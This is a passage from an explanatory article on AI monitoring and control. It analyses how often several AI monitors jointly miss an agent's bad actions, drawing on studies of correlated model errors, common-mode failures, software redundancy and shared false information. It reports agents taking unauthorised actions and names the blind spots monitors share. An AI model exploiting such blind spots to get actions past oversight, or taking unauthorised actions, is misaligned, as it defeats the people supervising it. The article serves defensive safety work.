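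Most of these errors were almost impossible to recognise from the information the monitors had. Of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's tools. In a repeat of the original test, Claude Code's monitor missed 67% of 24 unauthorised actions. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests, it missed 8% of the same actions, and the miss rates of the other two monitors fell to between 20% and 26%.

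A pair of monitors' joint miss rate can thus vary widely between kinds of error. Each product in this test judged its own agent's actions, so the results do not show how much the monitors' misses overlapped. But two monitors that missed 80% and 93% of the same set of actions would both miss at least 73% of them. If neither monitor has the rule that makes an action bad, choosing a less correlated pair does not fix the problem.

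### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured joint errors for pairs of AI models, using 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether claims from five datasets were true, including simple factual claims, answers to questions about a passage, and statements about whether a film review was positive. This gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. Accepting a false claim corresponds to a monitor missing a bad action, so the share of false claims that both models accept corresponds to the joint miss rate.

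Gorbett and colleagues took each model's verdicts from the probability it gave to the answer "yes" and, separately, from linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They built two kinds. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the logistic probe fits a logistic regression to the activations.

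Choosing a monitor from a different model family, as is commonly recommended, lowered the correlation but had little effect on how often both models were wrong.

| Probe | Models in the pair | Error correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

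Two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made pairs across families look worse. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the other three families, using mass-mean probes. In the two-monitor formula, the correlation term fell from 4.9% of false claims for pairs within a family to 3.8% for pairs across families, while the independent term rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. The total fell by about one percentage point, but this drop was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%.

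These probes had error rates of around 20%, so about half of their joint errors would be expected even if they erred independently. More accurate monitors would gain relatively more from using a different family. For two monitors that each miss 1% of bad actions, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the joint miss rate from 0.37% to 0.27%, a reduction of more than a quarter. That is still 27 times the 0.01% rate for independent monitors.

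Greater accuracy helped more. After an adjustment so that both methods called claims true equally often, probes accepted the same false claim in 9.1% of cases, compared with 13.3% for the models' own answers. Most of the drop came from the probes making fewer errors, which lowered the independent term from 9.3% to 5.4%. The correlation term barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%, and the correlation itself was slightly higher for the probes, at 0.28 compared with 0.25.

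On average, the second mass-mean probe caught 43% of the better probe's misses, far more than the 5% that Anthropic's testers caught, though the two figures come from very different tasks. The models judged fixed claims from existing datasets without reasoning first, which does not closely resemble how a monitor checks an agent. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

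### A lower bound that needs no labels

All these calculations require labels, so somebody must already know which claims are false or which actions are bad. Gorbett and colleagues also show how to calculate a minimum for the joint error rate without labels. Their method uses pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same error, and an operator can count it without knowing which claim is true.

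Suppose two models each judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in the same 10. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim, contradicting themselves. The joint error rate is 10%, but the contradictions only show that it is at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so without labels they look the same as correct answers.

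More unlabelled data of this kind cannot close the gap, because if both models accept one claim and reject its opposite, their verdicts would be the same whichever claim was true. The count of shared contradictions is therefore the highest lower bound the verdicts alone can support. The only upper bound is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, which is usually too high to be useful because it includes all their correct agreements.

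The lower bound is also weakest for consistent models. Two monitors that never contradict themselves would have a lower bound of zero even if they often made the same mistakes. When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the bound accounted for 30% to 78% of the joint errors in the models' own answers, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims in each pair, it accounted for 5% to 77%.

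An operator could try this with an agent's actions by asking both monitors, separately, whether a command deletes only the user's own files and whether it deletes at least one file belonging to someone else. If both monitors answer yes to both questions, they share an error about that command, and a person can find out which answer is wrong. The questions need careful wording, because the guarantee fails if both can have the same correct answer.

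The probes' confidence can help locate the shared errors that contradictions do not reveal. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted according to how close the less certain probe came to rejecting each one. Of the 10% that came closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both probes accepted. An operator with limited time for human review could use a similar ranking to choose which actions to check among those that two monitors let pass, though this would miss many errors where both monitors were confident.

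### Choosing the second monitor

Low correlation and a low miss rate are separate requirements. A monitor that flags 1% of actions at random has zero correlation with every other monitor, but it catches only 1% of their misses. If the first monitor misses 11% of bad actions, as Anthropic's does, a second that misses 86%, independently of the first, would lower the joint miss rate to about 9.5%. A second monitor that misses only 5% would lower it to 5% even if the first also missed all of those actions, which is the largest possible overlap and a correlation of about 0.65.

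Gorbett and colleagues found the same problem. On the dataset of simple facts, the least correlated pair of models both accepted 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On the questions about a passage, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs consisted of weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

The two requirements can also conflict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. An operator who already has one monitor should therefore compare candidates for the second by the share of the first monitor's misses each one catches, at a false alarm rate the operator can accept. This takes a large set of known bad actions, because a good first monitor misses few of them. Anthropic's 1,053 dangerous commands produced only 116 misses.

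## When every monitor misses the same error

Under the any-flag rule, a bad action gets through only when every monitor misses it. With two monitors, an operator can calculate exactly how often this happens from each monitor's miss rate and the correlation between their errors. With three or more, the miss rates and the correlation for every pair are not enough to determine it.

### Three monitors with identical pairwise figures

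Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of bad actions, and any two of them jointly miss 8%. By the two-monitor formula, each pair has a correlation of (0.08 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.25. Let q₀, q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the shares of bad actions that exactly zero, one, two and three monitors miss. These shares add up to 1, and they must also satisfy:

q₁ + 2q₂ + 3q₃ = 0.6

q₂ + 3q₃ = 0.24

The upper line adds up the three miss rates, so an action that two monitors miss counts twice. The lower line adds up the joint miss rates of the three pairs, so an action that all three monitors miss counts three times. Since the shares also sum to 1, there are three equations for four unknowns. Choosing q₃ fixes the others: q₂ = 0.24 − 3q₃, q₁ = 0.12 + 3q₃ and q₀ = 0.64 − q₃. No share can be negative, so q₃ can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.08.

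| Monitors that miss the action | Lowest joint miss rate | Highest joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 56% |
| Exactly one | 12% | 36% |
| Exactly two | 24% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 8% |

In the left column, each pair of monitors misses a different 8 of the 100 bad actions in the million-action example, and the third monitor catches all 8, so none get through. In the right column, every pair misses the same 8, and all 8 get through. An operator who tested the monitors two at a time would see the same figures in both cases.

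Even if every pair of monitors is independent, that doesn't determine how often all three miss the same error. If each monitor misses 20% of errors and each pair jointly misses 4%, as independent monitors would, all three could miss together anywhere from 0% to 4% of the time, whereas multiplying their miss rates gives 0.8%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a starker example, in which each of three models is wrong half the time and every pair is independent. All three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. Chen acknowledges that the mathematics is old, but people who combine AI models commonly report only the average pairwise correlation.

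### A shared cause

The two columns differ in whether there are some bad actions that every monitor misses for a common reason, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Chen models this as a common shock in which every model fails on a share π of cases. On the remaining cases, each model fails independently with probability α. The joint miss rate of k monitors is then π + (1 − π)αᵏ. As k grows, the second term approaches zero and the joint miss rate approaches π.

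If each monitor misses 20% of errors and any two both miss 8%, π is 5.9% and α is 15%. The beta distribution used for repeated checks can also produce the 20% and 8% miss rates, even though under it no action is certain to escape.

| Monitors | Joint miss rate, beta distribution | Joint miss rate, common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 5.9% |

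Five independent monitors would miss 0.032%. Both columns show far higher miss rates. Going from five monitors to ten cuts the misses to a quarter under the beta distribution but doesn't reduce them under the common shock. In that case, the money would be better spent on finding out what the 5.9% have in common.

An operator can find out which column applies by directly counting the errors that all the monitors miss, but not from any amount of pairwise data. Among 1,000 known bad actions, five monitors would all miss about 16 in one case and 59 in the other. The count has to cover the full set of monitors the operator will use, because joint miss rates for smaller groups do not determine the rate for a larger group of any size. For example, the rates for every group of three do not determine the rate for four.

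### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

Chen also measured how often 67 models from 21 providers fail together. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open-weight models, and the main test was MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 (5.2%) of the 330 problems that every model answered.

To test whether pairwise correlation could have predicted this, Chen used a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model of joint outcomes. It gives each AI model a hidden score on each problem, drawn from a bell curve, and counts the answer as wrong when the score falls below that model's threshold. The hidden scores are correlated just enough to reproduce how often pairs of models are wrong together. With one average correlation for all pairs, the copula predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of problems. A separate correlation for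 each pair raised the prediction to 2.3%, and a different copula that allows more clustering of failures gave 2.6%. Chen then drew random subsets of the pool. For two models, the prediction matched the observed rate by construction. It fell steadily further below the observed rate as the subsets grew, which is the pattern a common shock would produce.

It is easy to put the wrong correlation into the copula. The average correlation was 0.78 between the hidden scores and 0.53 between the right-or-wrong outcomes. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used 0.53, which predicted a joint failure rate of 0.16% and made the observed rate appear to be 32 times the prediction. With the correct value, 0.78, it is about 2.5 times the prediction. The two-monitor formula uses the correlation between right-or-wrong outcomes, so an operator should convert that correlation before using it in a copula.

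These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 17 shared failures. The 95% confidence interval for the joint failure rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted shared failures is 1.7 to 3.4. The models predicted seven to nine shared failures, so the excess is only eight to ten problems.

Some of these shared failures may be marking errors. If the reference answer is wrong, or the grading program doesn't recognize a correct answer in an unusual form, every model is marked wrong on that problem, and the results look like a shared blind spot. Chen had already replaced one grading program that misread long answers. The best single model still scored only 83.6%, which seems low for leading models of 2026 on problems of this kind, so some correct answers may still have been marked wrong. There is fairly good evidence that a shared tail exists, because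 it also appeared in other tasks, but its exact size is less certain.

| Task | Models | All wrong | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | up to 3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

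The programming result is useful because Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the grader, which rules out one kind of false shared failure. On the science questions, shared failures appeared only when Chen removed the answer options and asked for free responses. Five AI judges graded those responses. The share of questions that every model failed was 24% if all five judges had to accept an answer, and 3.8% if one was enough. The free-response test also used fewer models, which makes it more likely that all of them fail, so the format may not explain the entire difference.

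Still, the multiple-choice format probably explains much of this. With four options, a model guessing at random is right a quarter of the time, so at least one of 52 models is likely to guess correctly. A monitor chooses between only two verdicts, so a correct guess is even more likely, but random flags also stop acceptable actions.

### Effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) summarises the correlation between a panel's errors as a single number. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The models got 28% to 36% of the pairs wrong, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391.

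The number of effective votes comes from the formula that gave the effective sample size for bad steps within one run. For k judges with average correlation ρ, it is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For Kohli's panel this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of this kind cannot raise the figure above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The formula describes how much steadier an average becomes when more judges contribute, which matters for scoring and, more loosely, for majority votes. If each judge's error has variance v, the share of judges that are wrong on an item has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, while for n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items by majority vote, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns reached about 94%.

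But the formula uses only pairwise correlations, so it can't be used to calculate how often all the judges are wrong at once. The three monitors in the example above have 3/(1 + 2 × 0.25) = 2 effective votes whether their joint miss rate is 0% or 8%. An operator who treated them as two independent monitors would calculate a joint miss rate of 4%, which could be too high or too low. Likewise, the ten monitors in the table on shared causes have 3.1 effective votes in both columns, although their joint miss rate is 0.4% in one and 5.9% in the other.

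In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have shared fewer than one error. Raising the average error rate of 32.5% to the power of 2.18, the number of effective votes, would predict 86 shared errors. This misuse of effective votes overestimates the shared errors here, but it could underestimate them in other data.

A larger panel barely changed the number of effective votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same kinds of items and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes from the formula. They also computed two other effective sizes from the same answers. One, which measured how closely the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, was between 2.3 and 3.8. The other, which measured how varied the models' deviations from human opinion were, was between 4.2 and 6.5.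 An effective number of judges is therefore meaningful only when the judges' purpose is specified, and none of these three figures is a joint miss rate.

It is also hard to explain why the whole panel failed on the same 51 items. Of these, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22, fewer than half the annotators had chosen the supposedly correct label, so some of these "errors" reflect disagreement over the label rather than clear mistakes. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. The models seem to find the same items hard for reasons that human disagreement doesn't capture.

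The panel agreed unanimously on 319 items and was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). On the other 22 items that every judge got wrong, the judges split between two wrong labels, so their disagreement was at least a sign of a possible error. Monitors that can only flag or pass an action give no such sign when they all miss a bad one, because they have all passed it.

### Votes and single flags

A panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its best model even when the models rarely all miss the same question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

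The vote was wrong on 48 questions, and on 43 of those at least one model had the right answer. The right answers lost because when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that polling several models does not make the answer more reliable, which is a fair reading for legal questions. Someone who sees one model choose option B and fourteen choose option C has no good reason to prefer B.

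Choosing the right model for each question does not easily solve this problem. Chen tried four routers, programs that read a question and pick a model to answer it. On a mix of easier benchmarks, none improved on the best single model by more than about half a percentage point.

An any-flag rule avoids this problem because it flags an action even if only one of the fifteen monitors does, so nobody has to decide which monitor is right. If the 15 models had been monitors and the questions bad actions, a vote would have missed 15.7% of them and the any-flag rule 1.6%, but the any-flag rule would also have raised more false alarms.

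The 1.6% figure makes the rule look better than it is, though, because each question had four options and some of the lone correct answers were surely guesses. The best model was wrong on 29 questions, and at least one of the other 14 was right on 24 of them. But if 14 models guessed at random, at least one would pick the right option on 98% of questions, so this result alone does not show that the weaker models had information the best one lacked. The test also had no equivalent of an acceptable action, so we can't tell from it how many false alarms such a set of monitors would raise.

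The error correlation between two strong models can also overstate how often a large pool of models will all make the same error. In *FinGREAT* (2026), 44 models classified 483 passages from financial documents. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each made 35 errors, 27 of them on the same passages, a correlation of about 0.75. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models. Here too, the weaker models got some passages right by luck, and a few strong models would all be wrong together more often.

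All 15 models in the Colombian test got the same five questions wrong. Manrique and colleagues judged that one question referred to an official resolution the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. More or better models would not have supplied the missing resolution. On the other two questions, the correct options were "both" and "none", and models tended to choose something concrete instead. Only those two errors look like a weakness of the models themselves.

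### From answers to agents' actions

None of these four tests of shared errors involved a monitor that watches an agent. The models solved problems, compared sentences, answered legal questions and sorted passages. The algebra still applies to monitors because it holds for any yes-or-no outcome, and a forecast from pairs can still be too low for a large set. But the rates of 5.2%, 5.1%, 1.6% and 0.4% don't carry over, because they depend on how hard the items were, how many models took part and how reliable the answer key was. The share of a real agent's bad actions that every monitor misses could be higher or lower.

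Research closer to agents shows one reason monitors can miss the same error, which is that none of them sees any evidence of it. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took correct runs by agents that work with electronic health records and made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error, such as a skipped laboratory check or a tenfold dose. Six models judged the correct and faulty versions separately. When the models saw only the task and the agent's final answer, and the error had not changed that answer, they flagged faulty runs no more often than correct ones because the two versions looked identical to them.

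No choice of models can remove this blind spot. The judges in that condition flagged 56% of correct runs. Six judges flagging independently at that rate would raise at least one flag on over 99% of runs, whether faulty or correct, so a joint miss rate below 1% would not show that they could recognise errors. When Ghafouri showed the judges the agent's tool calls and the health record's responses, they flagged faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than correct ones where the final answer was unchanged, and their false alarm rate fell to 7%. The monitors in Yang and colleagues' test improved similarly once they could see the missing rules.

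A shared cause of missed errors can also lie in a step after the monitors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. A model scored each test conversation for the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalisation, and a separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation had failed. The gate reported no failures in 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

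The model flagged many of the problems. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes described faults in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. It had no category for such faults and filed nearly all of them under tone. The misfiling did not affect the outcome, because the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and did not use the model's scores. Connecting ten more models in the same way would not have changed the gate's result. A joint miss rate based only on the monitors' verdicts would omit this failure, so the rate should count the bad actions that the complete system fails to stop.

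The monitors' individual miss rates don't determine how many errors every monitor missed. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), three models checked records of agents' work containing 500 decisions that the models were supposed to find and report. They failed on 221, 139 and 111 of these. If their failures were independent, all three would have failed on about 14 decisions, but those totals are compatible with any number from 0 to 111.

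## What makes monitors fail on different errors

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before anyone used AI models as monitors. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. High costs mostly confined the method to safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because AI models have made programs much cheaper to write. The versions, like monitors, protect against errors only if they fail on different inputs.

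### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

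The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If their failures had been independent at those rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

In the published counts, an average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, and both programs in an average pair failed together on 13. If one correct program is enough, as under the any-flag rule, adding a second reduced failures by a factor of more than 50. If the programs had failed independently, it would have reduced them by a factor of nearly 2,000, to about 0.36. An error correlation of only about 0.02 between two randomly chosen programs accounted for this gap.

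Many of the shared failures came from programmers independently making the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs each failed on all 71.

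About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One explanation they suggested is that compilers and tests catch unusual mistakes more easily, so the common ones remain. Something similar could happen with monitors. An operator often learns that one monitor missed a bad action because another caught it. Fixing those misses is useful, but it doesn't help with actions that both monitors missed, so the remaining errors become more correlated.

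Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works, and their experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers.

### Difficulty that all monitors share

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs can fail together even if the programmers have no contact. Imagine all the programs that competent programmers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is μ² plus the variance of θ(x), where μ is the average failure rate. Failures are independent only if the variance is zero, that is, if every input is equally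 difficult.

The algebra is the same as for repeated checks by one monitor, but here each program can behave identically every time, and the only randomness is in which programs people happened to write. Two teams working in complete isolation can therefore still produce programs with correlated failures, because some inputs are harder than others.

The model also shows why adding a separately built monitor tends to work better than running the same one twice. Because θ(x) averages over many monitors, their individual weaknesses partly cancel out. The average joint miss rate of two different monitors from the same population is therefore never higher than the average for one monitor run twice. But drawing more monitors from that population doesn't remove the difficulty they share.

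*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed with different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA(x) or θB(x), and the joint failure rate is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the functions. The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

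For example, suppose half of an agent's bad actions are deletions and half are uploads to the wrong place. Monitor A misses 10% of the deletions and 30% of the uploads, and monitor B misses 30% of the deletions and 10% of the uploads, so each misses 20% overall. If A checks every action twice, independently, 5% of the bad actions get past both checks, because 0.1² and 0.3² average to 0.05. If A and B each check once, independently, 3% of each kind get past both (0.1 × 0.3), which is less than the 4% from multiplying their overall miss rates.

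### Two ways of finding faults in railway software

Littlewood and several co-authors later admitted that negative covariance may be unlikely for different versions of a program, but they thought it more plausible for different ways of finding faults, which is closer to what monitors do. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the model to an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers trained one group of computer science students to read code for faults and another to run functional tests, which check whether a program behaves as it should. The data came from 27 code checkers and 36 testers, who examined two programs with eight planted faults each.

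| Method | Missed in program 1 | Missed in program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code check | 41.2% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| One functional test | 47.2% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Two code checks by different people | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two functional tests by different people | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One code check and one functional test | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

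In both programs, combining code checking with testing worked better than using either method twice, although only the second program showed negative covariance. The combination helped because the two methods tended to miss different faults. Code checkers missed one fault in the second program 15% of the time, while testers missed it 94% of the time. For another fault, the figures were 81% and 28%.

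Littlewood and colleagues calculated the figures for pairs from the miss rates on each fault, which is valid only if a checker and a tester succeed or fail independently on any given fault. With only 16 faults, the size of the benefit and the sign of the covariance are both uncertain. The advantage over repeating the better method is more important because it appeared in both programs.

### A second check that may be perfect

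Covariance is hard to estimate for very reliable systems because they have so few failures to count. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid estimating it by pairing a complex subsystem with a very simple one. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems. Either can shut the reactor down, as in the any-flag rule. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim it is free of faults. It was allowed to fail in at most one in 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that an engineer might reasonably believe it has no design faults.

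For the simple system, Littlewood and Rushby therefore replace the probability of failing in a given emergency with pB, the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail. They assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. Both then fail only if the complex system fails in the given emergency and the simple system is imperfect. The complex system fails with probability pA, and learning that the simple one is imperfect does not change pA. The probability that both fail is therefore at most pA × pB. For example, if pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, this upper limit is one in 100,000.

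The multiplication is valid here because the worst-case assumption already allows for the maximum possible overlap. However, the result averages a 99% chance that the pair never fails and a 1% chance that it fails as often as one in 1,000 times. Running the system for longer does not average these out, because the simple system either has a fault or does not. An assessor who is unsure of both pA and pB also needs to consider whether one misunderstanding could make both worse than expected. If so, multiplying the two best guesses gives too low a figure.

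For an AI agent, a limit on permissions is the natural choice for the simple system. Suppose a model monitor misses 20% of attempts to delete production data, and the agent's database account has no permission to delete anything. If there is a 2% chance that the account is misconfigured, the joint miss rate for such deletions is at most 0.4% on average. Two model monitors that each miss 20% would have a joint miss rate of 4% if their errors were independent, and a lower rate only if each tended to catch what the other missed.

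This works only for actions that the simple check covers. A ban on deletions doesn't stop the agent from sending a file to the wrong customer, and a restricted account doesn't help if the agent can use another one, as in the earlier near miss where an agent tried to use an administrator's role to set up read-only billing access. To be perfect, the check also needs correct inputs. In the journal version of their argument, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) mention a 2008 accident in which an Airbus A330's software mishandled readings of the angle at which air met the wing. That software had no diverse backup, and they warn that processing sensor data can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. Similarly, a rule that protects every database labelled "production" won't protect a production database that someone forgot to label.

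### Different model families and training

Different AI models often give the same wrong answers, so buying monitors from different companies, the most obvious way to diversify them, may not stop them from missing the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the wrong answers of 349 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

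Kim and colleagues then used a regression to separate the influences on this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company raised it by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Both effects were small compared with the agreement that remained, since two models of average accuracy with neither feature in common would still have chosen the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. On the smaller leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation difference in either model's accuracy had more than twice the effect of a shared company.

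More accurate models agreed more on their errors even after this adjustment. Some of that agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Such mistakes probably don't explain all of it, because nearly all pairs, including pairs of weak models, agreed more than chance would predict.

These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong (the joint miss rate). The joint miss rate is the one that matters for monitors, because two monitors that both pass a bad action have necessarily given the same wrong verdict. The cross-family pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested were barely better on that measure than pairs within a family.

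A company name may be a poor guide to how differently two models work. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure the difference from the models' writing. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a compression program. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. To remove the influence of answer length and of which characters each model used, they repeated the comparison with each answer's contents shuffled and kept only the difference that the shuffled versions did not predict.

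On all ten benchmarks Tieman and Markou tried, models that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, or about −0.11 when they used a better measure of meaning. They also ranked all 501,942 possible sets of five models by diversity and took the top 200. Majority votes in these sets were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other sets of similar accuracy. The diverse sets also had 0.39 fewer questions per 100 on which all five models were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.72.

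That last figure is the closest to a joint miss rate, and it is direct evidence that choosing models by diversity can lower such a rate slightly. Tieman and Markou did not test agents or monitors. But the diversity measure needs no labelled errors, so an operator could use it to shortlist models before testing them on known bad actions.

There is less evidence about the effect of training itself. The effect of a shared base architecture suggests that two monitors built on the same underlying model will have more errors in common, but Kim and colleagues compared existing models and did not train any. Different training also does not guarantee different errors, as the students from two universities showed. Littlewood and Miller's result suggests training the second monitor on the kinds of error that the first often misses. To test this, one could train two monitors from the same model on different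 errors and count the errors that both miss.

### Different instructions

Changing a monitor's instructions takes very little effort and can change its verdicts, as Yagubyan's rewordings did. But a changed verdict may be a new mistake rather than a correction, so changed verdicts alone don't show that different instructions lower the joint miss rate.

Older work on software suggests that the benefit of slightly changing the input depends heavily on the error. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a follow-up to Knight and Leveson's experiment in which researchers slightly changed inputs that had made a program fail, then ran it again. The program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault.

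Rewording a question to a monitor is a similarly small change. It should help if the monitor missed an action because of how the question directed its attention, but do little if the monitor cannot interpret the command correctly. Dividing up the work may have a larger effect. One monitor could look only for data loss and another only for disclosure, which would give them different difficulty functions. An operator can easily test this by running two sets of instructions on known bad actions, then running one set twice, and comparing how many actions both runs miss in each case.

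### Different information

Monitors that read the same false information can all approve the same bad action, however different they are otherwise. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulated groups of three reviewers checking decisions based on policy documents or changes to computer systems. An action went ahead if enough reviewers approved it. In each faulty case, an error entered at one source, such as a measurement, a retrieved document or a tool.

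| Reviewers | Unsafe actions approved, two of three votes needed | Unsafe actions approved, all three votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model, shared source | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three models, shared source | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, separate sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three models, separate sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column corresponds to the any-flag rule, since one rejection stops the action. This rule helps even when reviewers share a source because, in the simulation, each reviewer had roughly a one in ten chance of rejecting an unsafe action despite the false information. Separate sources helped far more. Adding reviewers who shared a source did not help under majority rule. With seven reviewers and four votes needed, all 450 unsafe actions in the test went through.

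However, the simulation used no AI models. He and Yu set the probability that a fault would mislead a reviewer, and "three models" was only a label in the program. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if false information misled every model about equally, not whether a real model from another family would notice that something was wrong. He and Yu wrote 120 tasks to test this with real models but reported no results from them.

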